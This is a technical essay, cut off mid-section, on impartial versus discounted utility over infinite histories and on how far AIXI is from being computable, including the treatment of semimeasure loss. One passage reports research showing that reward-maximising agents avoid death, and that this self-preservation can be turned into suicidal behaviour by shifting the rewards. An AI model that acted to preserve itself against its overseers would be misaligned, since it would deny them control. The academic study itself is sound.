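Many moral philosophers hold that the date of a good should not affect its value. To check whether this is compatible with continuity, we can represent each history as a stream with a 1 for each date that has a good and a 0 for each date that has none. Finite anonymity, a weak form of impartiality, requires that swapping what happens on two dates leaves utility unchanged. Strong Pareto requires that one stream be better than another if it has at least as much good on every date and more on some date.

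Let eₙ be the stream with a single good at date n. Any eₙ turns into any other by one swap, so by impartiality they all have the same utility v. By strong Pareto, the empty stream 0000… has utility less than v. But as n grows, eₙ agrees with the empty stream for longer and longer, so by continuity the utility of eₙ approaches that of the empty stream. Since every eₙ has utility v, the empty stream must also have utility v, which is a contradiction.

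This proof uses only upper semicontinuity, which ensures that streams close to the empty one cannot be much better than it. The two conditions also rule out lower semicontinuity. Streams that have a good at every date except n all have the same utility, which is below that of the full stream 1111…, yet these streams approach the full stream as n grows. So an agent with lower-semicomputable values cannot satisfy both conditions either.

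A lower semicomputable utility function can be impartial if it does not also have to satisfy strong Pareto. The weighted count of button presses described earlier, which gives 1 − 2^−n for exactly n presses and 1 for infinitely many, is lower semicomputable and does not depend on when the presses happen. It violates strong Pareto only for streams with infinitely many presses, where one more press does not increase utility.

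### Koopmans and Diamond

The economists who first studied these conflicts mostly used the sup topology, which measures the distance between two streams by their largest difference at any single date. By this measure eₙ is always at distance 1 from the empty stream, so the proof above fails. Any two different streams of 0s and 1s are also at distance 1, so every function on such streams is continuous, and requiring continuity rules out nothing. If the good at each date can be any number between 0 and 1, continuity in the sup topology does rule out some functions, but it is still a weaker condition than continuity in the product topology.

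Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that simple postulates about the utility of an endless consumption programme imply impatience for broad classes of programmes. None of the postulates mentions impatience. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, sets out Koopmans's version of 1972, which ranks all bounded streams by five axioms:

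- Continuity: the ranking is continuous in the sup topology.
- Sensitivity: a change at the first date alone sometimes matters.
- Independence: how the ranking compares streams that differ only at the first date, only at the first two dates, or only after the first date does not depend on what they have in common.
- Stationarity: for some first-date value, two streams that share it rank in the same order as the streams that remain when we delete it and move everything else one date earlier.
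- Monotonicity: a stream with at least as much at every date is at least as good.

A ranking that satisfies all five conditions is always a discounted sum, (1 − α)(u(x₁) + α u(x₂) + α² u(x₃) + …), with α strictly between 0 and 1 and u continuous and never decreasing. The constant factor α comes from independence and stationarity together, and continuity alone does not require it.

In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) examined what several sets of axioms imply about impatience in both topologies. His best-known result, which he credited to Menahem Yaari, is that no complete ranking of streams with values between 0 and 1 satisfies sup continuity, strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

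A slowly oscillating stream shows why. Let x climb from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/2, return to 0 in steps of 1/3, climb again in steps of 1/4, and so on, so that it reaches both 0 and 1 infinitely often while its steps shrink towards zero. If x has the value 1 at date n, we can move that value to the front and shift the values before it one date later. This rearranges only finitely many dates, so the new stream is exactly as good as x. The new stream matches (1, x), which is x delayed by one date with a 1 placed before it, up to date n, and from date n + 1 onwards the two differ by at most one small step. This difference shrinks to zero as n grows, so by continuity (1, x) is exactly as good as x. The same argument with dates at which x has the value 0 shows that (0, x) is also exactly as good as x, but strong Pareto makes (1, x) better than (0, x).

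Dropping continuity is a natural response, but it does not remove the conflict. Lauwers considers continuity a rather technical condition compared with the other two, and it depends on an arbitrary choice of distance. However, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that no real-valued function on streams, continuous or not, satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto, even if the value at each date can only be 0 or 1.

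To see why, number the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃, …. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a good at every date n for which qₙ < r, and let y(r) be x(r) with one extra good at some other date. If a utility function U satisfies strong Pareto, U(y(r)) is greater than U(x(r)), which leaves a gap between them. Let s be larger than r. The stream x(s) has all the goods of x(r) and infinitely many more. We can swap dates to move the extra good in y(r) to a date at which x(s) also has one, without changing the utility of y(r). So y(r) is worse than x(s), and the gap for r lies entirely below the gap for s. The gaps therefore never overlap, and each contains a different rational number. But there are uncountably many values of r and only countably many rational numbers, so no such U exists.

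Therefore, no agent that maximises expected utility can be impartial in this sense and also respond to every improvement, however much computing power it has.

### Rankings that nobody can write down

A ranking need not be defined by assigning numbers to streams. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking can satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. He started with a partial ranking, in which one stream beats another if finitely many of its dates can be reordered so that it gives at least as much as the other at every date and more at some date. A standard lemma extends any such partial ranking to a complete one, but it depends on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain selections exist without giving a way to make them.

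Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proved that no complete, impartial ranking of streams with values between 0 and 1 is measurable if it satisfies even weak Pareto, which requires one stream to be better than another if it has more good at every date. This means we cannot consistently assign a probability to the event that one randomly chosen stream is at least as good as another.

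The proof for streams of 0s and 1s, where Zame assumes strong Pareto, is short. Suppose the ranking is measurable and two streams are generated by fair coin tosses. Reordering finitely many dates in the same way in both streams does not affect which is better, so by the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law the first stream is better with probability 0 or 1. The second is better with the same probability, and both cannot be better, so the probability is 0. Almost all pairs are therefore tied, and some stream z is tied with almost every random stream. Reversing the first toss of a random stream gives another random stream, which is almost certainly tied with z too. But the new stream has one more 1 or one fewer, so by strong Pareto the two cannot both be tied with z.

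If the axiom of choice is replaced by a weaker version that is enough for almost all of classical analysis, the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute that a complete, impartial and Paretian ranking exists. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can define a particular ranking and prove that it has these three properties.

Zame's paper also wrongly claimed that an impartial ranking always leaves almost all pairs of streams without a strict order. Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction with the same title as the original paper, describe an impartial ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and strictly orders almost all pairs. Zame had treated a measure of non-measurable sets as if it added up like an ordinary probability. The later theorems are unaffected because they apply that step only to sets assumed to be measurable.

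Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. For streams of 0s and 1s, he requires only that changing infinitely many 0s to 1s, and no 1s to 0s, makes a stream better. From any complete, impartial ranking that meets this condition, he constructs a non-Ramsey set, which is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some not in it. The axioms of set theory without choice do not prove that such a collection exists. Greinecker and Nielsen cite a 2023 result by Ram Sewak Dubey and Giorgio Laguzzi that derives another kind of irregular set from such rankings.

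Explicit rankings are possible if they are allowed to leave some pairs unranked. The overtaking criterion prefers one stream to another if its running total is higher at every date from some point on. It ranks (0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, …) above (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, …), because the first stream's running total is higher at every date. The version that Lauwers describes, which allows ties at some dates, also prefers 1010… to 0101…, although the second stream only delays each good by one date.

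Requiring 1010… and 0101… to be tied conflicts with stationarity and strong Pareto. Swapping the first two dates of 1010… gives 011010…, so all three streams would be tied. Since 011010… and 0101… both begin with 0, stationarity lets us delete that 0, so 11010… is tied with 1010…. It is then also tied with 0101…. But 11010… is 0101… with an extra good at the first date, so strong Pareto requires it to be strictly better.

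An explicit rule can also be uncomputable. One stream overtakes another if there is a date after which its total is always ahead. This condition has the same form as the goal about long-run average reward, so no finite part of the two streams is enough to establish which one overtakes the other.

### How slowly can the weights fall?

Continuity requires the weight of the far future to shrink to zero but does not limit how slowly. Let each date t bring a reward between 0 and 1, and let utility be the sum of the rewards with weights

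w(t) = 1/((t + 1) ln²(t + 1)), for t = 1, 2, 3, ….

These weights add up to about 2.11. The weights after a late step N add up to about 1/ln N, because 1/(x ln² x) is the derivative of −1/ln x. The last 1 per cent of the total, about 0.0211, therefore begins where ln N is about 47.4, at around step 4 × 10^20. If each step lasts a second, that is about 900 times the present age of the universe.

| Weights | Steps that carry 90% of the weight | 99% | 99.9% |
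|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9^t | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99^t | 230 | 459 | 688 |
| 1/((t + 1) ln²(t + 1)) | 113 | 4 × 10^20 | 7 × 10^205 |

The slow weights still put 49 per cent of the total on the first step. Starting the same series at 1,001 instead of 2 reduces that share to about 0.014 per cent, and the last 1 per cent of the total then begins at around step 10^300.

The weight remaining on the future can fall to zero arbitrarily slowly. For any decreasing sequence of positive numbers that tends to zero, we can set the weight of each step to the drop from one number to the next. The weight remaining after each step is then the next number in the sequence, and the utility function is continuous. The weights also need not favour early steps. A continuous utility function can treat the first trillion steps exactly alike, or depend only on what happens at step one million, but it cannot treat all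 steps alike.

The one restriction computability adds is that the horizon cannot grow faster than every computable function as the error shrinks, because a program can find a horizon for each error. The horizon of a continuous but uncomputable function can grow that fast. For example, let B(k) be the largest number that any of the first k programs prints, as in de Blanc's proof, and let utility be the sum of 2^−k over those k for which the agent presses on day B(k). Pressing on day B(k) adds at least 2^−k to utility, so the horizon for any smaller error is at least B(k), which eventually exceeds every computable function of k.

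Slow weights conflict with stationarity because the ratio between neighbouring weights changes over time. With the weights in the table, one good at step 1 is better than three at step 2, but three goods at step 101 are better than one at step 100. An agent that started the weights afresh every day would plan to wait for the three goods, then change its mind at step 100. An agent with a single utility function over complete histories keeps the original weights, so it has no reason to change its plan. It also becomes more patient with age. At step 1,000, half of the remaining weight lies beyond about step one million.

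### Impartiality or continuity?

The case for treating all dates alike predates these theorems. Henry Sidgwick argued that the time at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper on saving began the mathematical study of the subject, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". On this view, an axiom that forces an agent to discount is a bad one. *Sustainable Growth and the Green Golden Rule* (1993) adds the practical worry that climate change, species extinction and nuclear waste may have their main effects in the very long run, which barely counts at any positive discount rate.

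In a later paper on economic growth, printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans also began from equal treatment of generations, but reported that no utility function combines it with other reasonable postulates. Giving extra weight to more populous generations made the problem worse, because postponing the reward for an initial sacrifice still further always increased utility. He therefore accepted a positive discount rate, and a participant in the discussion of the paper described his approach as "adjusting preferences to opportunities". In his Nobel lecture he called it "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin" that impatience merely denies distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption that would require a large sacrifice from the present.

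The strongest moral argument on his side is Kenneth Arrow's. Suppose the first generation can make an investment that benefits every later generation. If all generations count equally, the endless benefits outweigh any finite loss, and the first generation must sacrifice almost everything. The second generation then faces the same demand. Arrow found this morally unacceptable and concluded that generations should not be weighted strictly equally.

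Lauwers replies that the argument assumes later generations are never worse off than the present one. He imagines a forest. Each generation can live on a sustainable harvest worth 0.25 for ever. Alternatively, n generations hold back and receive 0.1 each, the next n cut at full speed and receive 1 each, and everyone after them receives 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best destructive plan has n = 79 and is worth about 0.3025, so the discounting agent fells the forest and leaves nothing to any generation after the 158th. A more patient discounter does the same but waits longer. (Below a discount factor of about 0.22, the agent is so impatient that it keeps the forest, because 0.25 today is better than 0.1.)

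This objection applies to constant discount factors, but not to every continuous utility function. With the slow weights in the table, the best destructive plan is to cut after one generation, which is worth only about 0.18, so the agent keeps the forest. Under a discount factor close to 1, generations n + 1 to 2n carry almost a quarter of the total weight for some n, whereas no such block carries more than about 13 per cent under the slow weights.

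An agent with slow weights still violates Sidgwick's principle, and someone who regards the principle as absolute will not accept even a small violation. But Basu and Mitra's theorem shows that giving up continuity is not enough to satisfy the principle. A strictly impartial agent must also ignore some improvements or do without a utility function. Lauwers prefers to give up completeness. He regards gaps in the ranking as the natural result of an unbiased position, and notes that an impartial rule can be used to rule out gross inequities before discounting.

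Chichilnisky proposed a compromise that keeps a utility function but drops continuity in the product topology. She adds to the discounted sum a term that depends only on how the stream behaves in the limit, so that neither the present nor the far future alone determines the ranking. If this term must be additive and defined for every bounded stream, the problem of explicit description returns, because the term then amounts to a purely finitely additive measure. Lauwers (2010) shows in *Purely finitely additive measures are non-constructible objects* that nobody can prove without the axiom of choice that such a measure exists. Using the lower limit of the running average avoids this problem, but that term is not additive.

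The compromise also brings back procrastination. Suppose an agent either spends or saves each day. Its utility is its discounted spending, scaled so that spending every day is worth 1, plus the lower limit of the proportion of days on which it has saved. If the discount factor is α, spending for N days and then saving for ever is worth 2 − α^N, which rises with N, but spending for ever is worth only 1. No policy is best, for the same reason as with the button whose reward grows with waiting.

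## How far is AIXI with discounted rewards from being computable?

A discounted sum of rewards is a computable and continuous utility function, so an optimal policy for it exists in every environment. But no program can compute the actions of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which maximises such a sum without knowing which environment it is in. This is because of its prior beliefs and the requirement that it pick exactly the best action.

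### What AIXI is

AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Given the agent's actions, such an environment ν assigns a probability to each finite sequence of percepts, and this probability cannot depend on later actions. The probabilities of a sequence's possible continuations may sum to less than the probability of the sequence itself, so ν is a semimeasure. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, informally interpret the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends.

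Each environment starts with a weight w(ν) proportional to 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The universal mixture ξ is the weighted sum over all these environments:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(percepts | actions).

Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards the environments that predicted the agent's percepts well. The mixture ξ is lower semicomputable, meaning a program can approximate it from below, but it is not computable. Leike and Hutter point out that ξ would not even be lower semicomputable if ν instead gave the probability of each next percept, with those probabilities again lower semicomputable.

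Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount weights γ(1), γ(2), … have a finite sum. The value of a policy from step t onwards is

(1/Γ_t) × (γ(t) E[r_t] + γ(t+1) E[r_{t+1}] + …), with Γ_t = γ(t) + γ(t+1) + ….

E is the expectation under ξ, given the history so far. Dividing by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1. AIXI is any policy that maximises this value after every history.

The utility function is not what makes AIXI uncomputable. Suppose an agent has the same utility function but knows that it is in a particular computable environment that never ends. To get within ε of the best value, it can ignore everything beyond a finite horizon, list all the actions and percepts up to that point, and work backwards to the best action now. A program can do this. (Leike and Hutter assume only that the discount weights are computable, but to find the horizon a program must also be able to compute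 their sum.)

AIXI is uncomputable whichever universal computer we use to measure program length. Suppose some program computed its policy. We could build an environment that runs this program alongside the agent. It gives reward 0 until the agent first deviates from the program's predictions, and reward 1 from then on. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight w in the mixture. While AIXI follows its policy, it learns to predict its own rewards, and its expected value falls towards 0. But deviating always has an expected value of at least w, because every percept so far has matched this environment and the environment has lost no weight. At some point AIXI would do better to deviate, which contradicts our assumption.

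### Counting quantifiers

Leike and Hutter use the arithmetical hierarchy to describe how far AIXI is from being computable. The hierarchy classifies questions about whole numbers by the quantifiers needed to state them. Program n halts if there is a step k at which it halts, and a program can check any given step. Questions of this form, "there is a k such that …", make up the level Σ₁. Questions of the form "for every k, …", such as whether program n runs for ever, make up Π₁. Two alternating quantifiers give Σ₂ ("there is a k such that for every m …") and Π₂ ("for every k there is an m such that …"). Whether a program prints infinitely many numbers is a Π₂ question, since it does so if for every step k there is a later step m at which it prints a number.

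A question belongs to Δₙ if we can state it in both Σₙ and Πₙ form. Δ₁ contains the questions that a program can answer, because it can search for a "yes" and a "no" at the same time. Δ₂ contains the limit-computable questions, for which a program's guesses eventually settle on the right answer, although there is no general way to tell when they have settled. We can place a policy in the hierarchy by asking, for each finite history and action, whether the policy takes that action after that history.

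An oracle for the halting problem answers every Δ₂ question, and stronger oracles answer questions at higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. A policy, unlike the button goal, depends only on the finite history so far, so a strong enough oracle always makes it computable.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the bounds below for an infinite discounted future. A policy is "near-optimal" if, after every history, its value is within a fixed ε of the best possible value. The two versions of AIXI differ in how they count rewards if the environment might end.

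| Agent | Optimal policy | Near-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable environment that never ends | Δ₂ | Δ₁ (computable) |
| AIXI, recursive value | Δ₃, Σ₁-hard | Δ₂ (limit computable), Σ₁-hard |
| AIXI, iterative value | Δ₄, Π₂-hard | Δ₃, Π₂-hard |

Each Δ entry is an upper bound, meaning that some policy of the required kind belongs to that class. "Σ₁-hard" is a lower bound, meaning that a program with access to the policy could answer every Σ₁ question, including the halting problem.

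The hardness results for AIXI hold only for specially chosen universal computers. One construction gives a large weight to an environment that behaves like ξ until it sends the agent a signal encoding a number n. One action then brings reward 1/2 forever. The other brings reward 1 forever if program n halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The wrong choice loses at least 1/8 of the maximum value, so even an agent that tolerates a loss of 1/9 must correctly decide whether program n halts.

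### Ties between actions

The gap between the two columns comes from ties. If a program's estimates of two actions' values converge and the values differ, the program eventually identifies the better action. If the values are equal, the order of the estimates may keep changing forever, so a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate would never settle on one. Deciding whether there is a tie can therefore take one more level than estimating the values.

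This problem arises even in a computable environment. Suppose the environment sends the agent a number n, and the agent then chooses a left or right lever. It receives reward 1 on every later step, with one possible exception. If program n halts and prints 0, an agent that chose left gets no reward on the step when the program halts. If the program prints 1, the same happens to an agent that chose right. No program can choose optimally for every n, because we could write a program that computes the choice for its own number and then prints the digit that makes that choice wrong. With a discount of 0.9, however, a single reward lost 22 or more steps later is worth less than 1% of the total. A near-optimal agent can run program n for 22 steps and, if it has not halted, choose either lever.

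In this example, the agent cannot avoid the problem by always preferring the same lever in a tie. Some of Leike and Hutter's own hardness results do depend on how the agent breaks ties. They show that an agent can face Π₂-hard choices even when it knows a particular lower-semicomputable environment, but only if it breaks ties in favour of one action. The other action in their construction is always optimal, so an agent that always takes it can act optimally without computing anything.

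Requiring only near-optimality removes the problem for AIXI in the same way. The program can, for example, keep its current action unless another looks better by more than some margin. Once the estimates have nearly converged, every switch improves the true value by almost that margin or more, so the program switches only finitely many times. The value of its final action is within the margin of the best action's value.

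Leike and Hutter's proof ends here, but bounding the loss from each action does not bound the loss from the whole policy. With a discount of 0.99, the next reward accounts for only 0.01 of the total value, so an agent that accepted a loss of 0.01 at every step could pass up every reward. Allowing a loss of ε/2 on the first step, ε/4 on the second and so on limits the total loss to ε. The policy remains limit computable because, as Leike and Hutter observe, the tolerance can shrink at any computable rate. Its value then also converges to the best possible value over time.

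### Surviving for ever

The two AIXI rows differ because of how Hutter originally defined value. His iterative definition takes the expected reward up to step m, counting only histories that last until step m, and then takes the limit as m goes to infinity. If a history ends earlier, the rewards the agent has already received in it are not counted.

In Leike and Hutter's example, one action brings a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other brings a tiny reward, say 0.01, and then an endless future with no rewards. An agent with the iterative value takes the 0.01, because it counts only the rewards in endless histories. The recursive value weights every reward by the probability that the agent receives it, so an agent that uses this value takes the reward of 1. It is called recursive because the value now is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

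The recursive value is also easier to approximate. Rewards are never negative, so the expected total can only grow as m grows. A program can increase m while refining its estimates of the probabilities, and its total rises towards the true one. It gets the value after a given history by dividing by the probability of that history and by Γ_t, both of which it can also approximate from below. The quotient may rise and fall, but it converges, so the recursive value is limit computable.

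Under the iterative definition, the total can fall as m grows, because more histories end. The program has to find the limit of its estimates for each m and then the limit of those results. In general it cannot combine the two steps, which raises the bound by one level. Similarly, the usual version of Solomonoff's prior is lower semicomputable, but for some universal computers the version that discards programs whose output stops is not even limit computable.

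If the agent's lifetime is a fixed number of steps, the second limit disappears, and near-optimal AIXI is limit computable under either definition. The two definitions agree exactly if the environment is certain to continue forever.

When the future is infinite, using the recursive value and allowing a tolerance of ε gives the limit-computable agent in the table. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, states this for every lower-semicomputable prior, so the result does not depend on the weights 2^−K(ν).

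### What the later versions changed

The journal version combines the 2015 paper with a companion, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). It keeps the bounds in the table but makes the recursive value the default and swaps the meanings of V and W, the symbols for the two kinds of value.

It also replaces the proof that places the iterative value in the hierarchy. The original proof relied on "the limit is above q" being equivalent to "the sequence is above q infinitely often", which is false for a sequence that falls towards q. The new proof has the opposite error for a sequence that rises towards q. Requiring the sequence to stay below some rational number less than q fixes this, so the bound still holds.

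The abstracts of both papers and of the thesis state that AIXI is not limit computable. For the iterative value this follows, given a suitable universal computer, because a Π₂-hard policy cannot be in Δ₂. For the recursive value, which Leike and Hutter prefer, the optimal policy has only been proved Σ₁-hard, which is compatible with limit computability. The results therefore leave open whether an exactly optimal policy for the recursive value can be limit computable.

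### Must an ideal agent be limit computable?

Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that any ideal for a perfect agent has to be limit computable. They say a model without this property would be "useless to guide practical research", because no ordinary program can approach it, however long it runs.

But limit computability helps less in practice than this suggests. With the universal computer for which even near-optimal AIXI must solve the halting problem, no program can calculate how long its guesses take to settle. If one could, it could wait that long and then output the right action, which would make the policy computable. A researcher who stops the program after a year therefore doesn't know whether its choice is any good.

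The requirement is also too strict if it applies to the ideal policy itself. Even if exactly optimal AIXI is not limit computable, some limit-computable policies come as close to its value as we like. Because we can approach its value in this way, the ideal is just as useful even though its exact choices in ties are harder to determine.

AIXI can also be used to define intelligence. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI's optimality underlies the Legg–Hutter score, which measures an agent's intelligence by its performance across all computable environments, weighted towards the simple ones. The paper calls the incomputability of AIXI and the score "the big crux", but uses both to explain what general intelligence is. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extend AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts,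 and suggest that this extension might become a gold standard for multi-agent learning. Their construction uses reflective oracles, the imaginary devices from the discussion of procrastination. These can meet Leike and Hutter's requirement, because the thesis constructs a reflective oracle that is limit computable.

A more serious problem is that a limit-computable ideal can still be a bad guide. For any computable policy, we can choose a universal mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to an environment where the agent receives reward 1 as long as it follows that policy. The policy's initial value is then within ε of the optimum, however foolish the policy is. Leike's thesis shows that other priors can stop AIXI from exploring. In a task with reward 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can leave AIXI predicting only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than random guessing.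 Leike concludes that AIXI's optimality is relative to the choice of prior.

Leike and Hutter therefore also consider Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which explores whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount and otherwise acts like AIXI. They replace its optimal policies with near-optimal ones to get a limit-computable agent whose average shortfall from the best value tends to zero in every computable environment. This requires the effective horizon to grow more slowly than the agent's age. A constant discount such as 0.9 meets the condition, but the slowly falling weights of the previous section do not, because their horizon grows faster than the agent's age.

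To meet even this standard of eventually doing well in every environment, an agent has to try options that might be traps, because any of them might lead to a large reward. Once it is in a trap it can't escape, every action is equally good, so it meets the standard without ever earning another reward.

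## Can AIXI pursue a utility function instead of rewards?

AIXI maximises a discounted sum of rewards that arrive with its percepts. An agent with another goal, such as lighting a lamp as early as possible, needs a different utility function over histories. Wyeth and Hutter show how to give AIXI any continuous utility function. This is difficult because some of AIXI's hypotheses predict its percepts only up to a certain step, and a utility function over complete histories gives no value to a history that ends early.

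### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Each of AIXI's hypotheses corresponds to a program that reads the agent's actions and outputs percepts, possibly using random bits. One such program outputs three percepts and then searches for an odd perfect number before it outputs the fourth. If no odd perfect number exists, the program never gets past the third. No algorithm can identify all the programs that stop producing percepts in this way, so AIXI has to keep them in its mixture ξ. The probabilities that ξ gives to the possible next percepts therefore add up to less than 1, a shortfall called semimeasure loss.

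Suppose the mixture gives probability 0.5 to percept A and 0.3 to percept B, which leaves 0.2 missing. Suppose also that A leads to utility 10 and B to utility 4, whatever happens later, and that no more probability goes missing after this step. The expected utility depends on how we read the missing 0.2:

- It may be the probability that the history ends, for example because the agent dies. Someone then has to choose a utility d for the ended history, and the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2d = 6.2 + 0.2d.
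- It may be pure ignorance. The probability of A could then be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and an agent that assumes the worst uses 0.5 for each percept and gets 7.
- We may ignore the silent hypotheses and rescale the other probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375, which gives 7.75. This method is called Solomonoff normalisation.

Wyeth and Hutter develop the interpretations of the missing probability as an ending and as ignorance. They see no canonical way to redistribute that probability, let alone a lower-semicomputable one.

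### The missing probability as death

To calculate with histories that end, Wyeth and Hutter enlarge the space of infinite histories to include all the finite ones. Let ν(x) be the probability that a history begins with x, given a policy and a hypothesis. Their Theorem 7 states that these numbers determine exactly one ordinary probability measure P on the enlarged space. It gives the event that the history ends right after x the probability

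P(x) = ν(x) − Σ ν(xs),

where s ranges over the possible next steps, each an action and a percept. In the example, P gives 0.2 to the empty history. The proof applies Carathéodory's extension theorem, the standard tool for extending probabilities from cylinder sets to more complicated sets.

The generalised AIXI has a continuous utility function on the enlarged space and chooses a policy that maximises ordinary expected utility under P, with ξ as the hypothesis. Continuity now constrains ended histories too. As histories, ended or not, share longer and longer beginnings with an endless history, their utilities must converge to its utility. A best policy then exists because the set of policies is compact, as before. The discounted reward sum meets the continuity requirement if an ended history gets the rewards it has already collected. A fixed penalty for ending, however late the end comes,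 violates it because every endless history has ended histories arbitrarily close to it. Any penalty for death must therefore shrink to zero as death comes later.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove that, under the death reading, a history that ends gives any policy the same value as one that enters a state with reward 0 forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, nothing is worse than that state, so an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that is certain to kill it, as long as some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, nothing is better, so the agent takes such an action whenever it can.

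Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. This normally makes no difference, because it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. Here it matters because the deduction stops when the agent dies. Martin and colleagues suggest that this could serve as a safety device, since an agent designed to seek its own death would destroy itself once it became competent enough. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

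An agent that has to learn its environment also treats its own survival as evidence that it is safe. Suppose each step ends the history with probability 0.1. AIXI's mixture also contains a safe hypothesis that makes the same predictions, rescaled so that the history never ends. Each step that AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis against the safe one by 0.9, so after 44 steps they are less than a hundredth of their starting value. No observation can raise them again, because only AIXI's death would favor the dangerous hypothesis, and AIXI can't observe its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that, in a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero along the path it takes, whatever the true risk. But an AIXI that never jumps off a cliff may still believe that the jump would kill it.

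Wyeth doubts that the missing probability has much to do with death. In an informal post that preceded the paper, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, he argues that under the mixture, histories end mainly after beginnings with short descriptions, many of which have no connection with anything that could destroy the agent. AIXI could also foresee the destruction of its hardware without expecting its history to end. For example, it might predict an endless run of blank percepts, like those from a broken camera.

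### Assuming the worst

On the ignorance reading, ν stands for a whole set of probability measures on the infinite histories. To define this set, we first extend ν from beginnings to any measurable set S of infinite histories. ν(S) is the probability under P that the history either is endless and lies in S, or ends and has all its continuations in S. The missing 0.2 in the example counts towards the set of all histories, which gets probability 1, but not towards those that begin with A or those that begin with B. The set of measures that ν stands for is called its core, and it contains every probability measure that gives each set S at least ν(S). In his post, Wyeth pictures a malevolent being called Murphy, who distributes the missing probability among the possible continuations to hurt the agent as much as he can.

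The Choquet integral computes the result. For a utility function u that is never negative, it is

∮ u dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db.

If ν were an ordinary probability measure, this integral would be the expected utility, which adds up the chance that utility reaches b over every level b. In the example, utility is certain to reach every level up to 4 and reaches the levels between 4 and 10 with probability 0.5, so the integral is 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 7, which matches the worst case computed above. Wyeth and Hutter take the general result, that the integral of a bounded function is its lowest expected value over the core, from earlier work by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler.

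The Choquet integral is also an ordinary expected utility under P on the enlarged space, where each ended history gets the utility of its worst continuation (more exactly, the greatest lower bound of its continuations' utilities). This is Wyeth and Hutter's Lemma 12, and it holds because an ended history x counts towards ν(u ≥ b) exactly when all its continuations have utility at least b. An agent that assumes the worst about its missing probability therefore still obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with its utility function extended in this way.

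Their definition takes the worst case over the agent's future actions as well as its percepts. Suppose a first press on day t is worth 0.9^(t−1), and the agent has firmly decided to press tomorrow, but some hypotheses make no predictions after tonight. In the worst continuation the agent never presses, so it assigns a value of 0 to the case where predictions stop, even though it knows that it plans to press.

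### A perilous environment

The recursive value, which weights each reward by the probability that the agent receives it, is a special case of the Choquet integral. The two are equal when there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative and 0 is one of them (Theorem 11). The worst continuation of any finite history is then an endless run of zeros, so a history that ends is worth exactly the rewards already collected.

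Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the role of the zero with what they call a "perilous" environment. The agent has two actions, 1 and 2, and the reward equals the number of the action. Action 2 ends the history with probability 1/2, before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^−t. An agent that always takes action 1 gets

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

An agent that always takes action 2 receives its reward at step t with probability 2^−t, so its recursive value is

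2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

The safe policy has the higher recursive value. But 0 is not a possible reward here, so Theorem 11 does not apply. Wyeth and Hutter remark that the Choquet integral of the risky policy is higher than its recursive value, but they do not calculate it. Since no reward is below 1, the worst case guarantees a reward of 1 at every step, including after the predictions run out, which contributes 1 in total. The risky policy also earns an extra 1 at step t with probability 2^−t, which adds 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Its Choquet integral is therefore 4/3, which ranks it above the safe policy.

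This reversal depends on which rewards we list as possible. If we add 0 to the list, the worst continuation gives no reward and the risky policy's value falls back to 2/3, even though the environment never gives a reward of 0. In general, if the lowest listed reward is c, between 0 and 1, the risky policy is worth 2/3 + 2c/3 and beats the safe one when c > 1/2.

The recursive value also has a weakness, which Martin and colleagues found. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the safe policy earns nothing and the risky one has a recursive value of 1/3, so the recursive ranking reverses too. The Choquet integrals each drop by 1, from 1 and 4/3 to 0 and 1/3. Shifting the rewards doesn't change the choices of an agent that assumes the worst, but those choices depend on what its designers count as the worst possible reward. If an agent instead treats missing probability as death, its choices depend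 on where its designers put zero on the reward scale.

### Approximating the value from below

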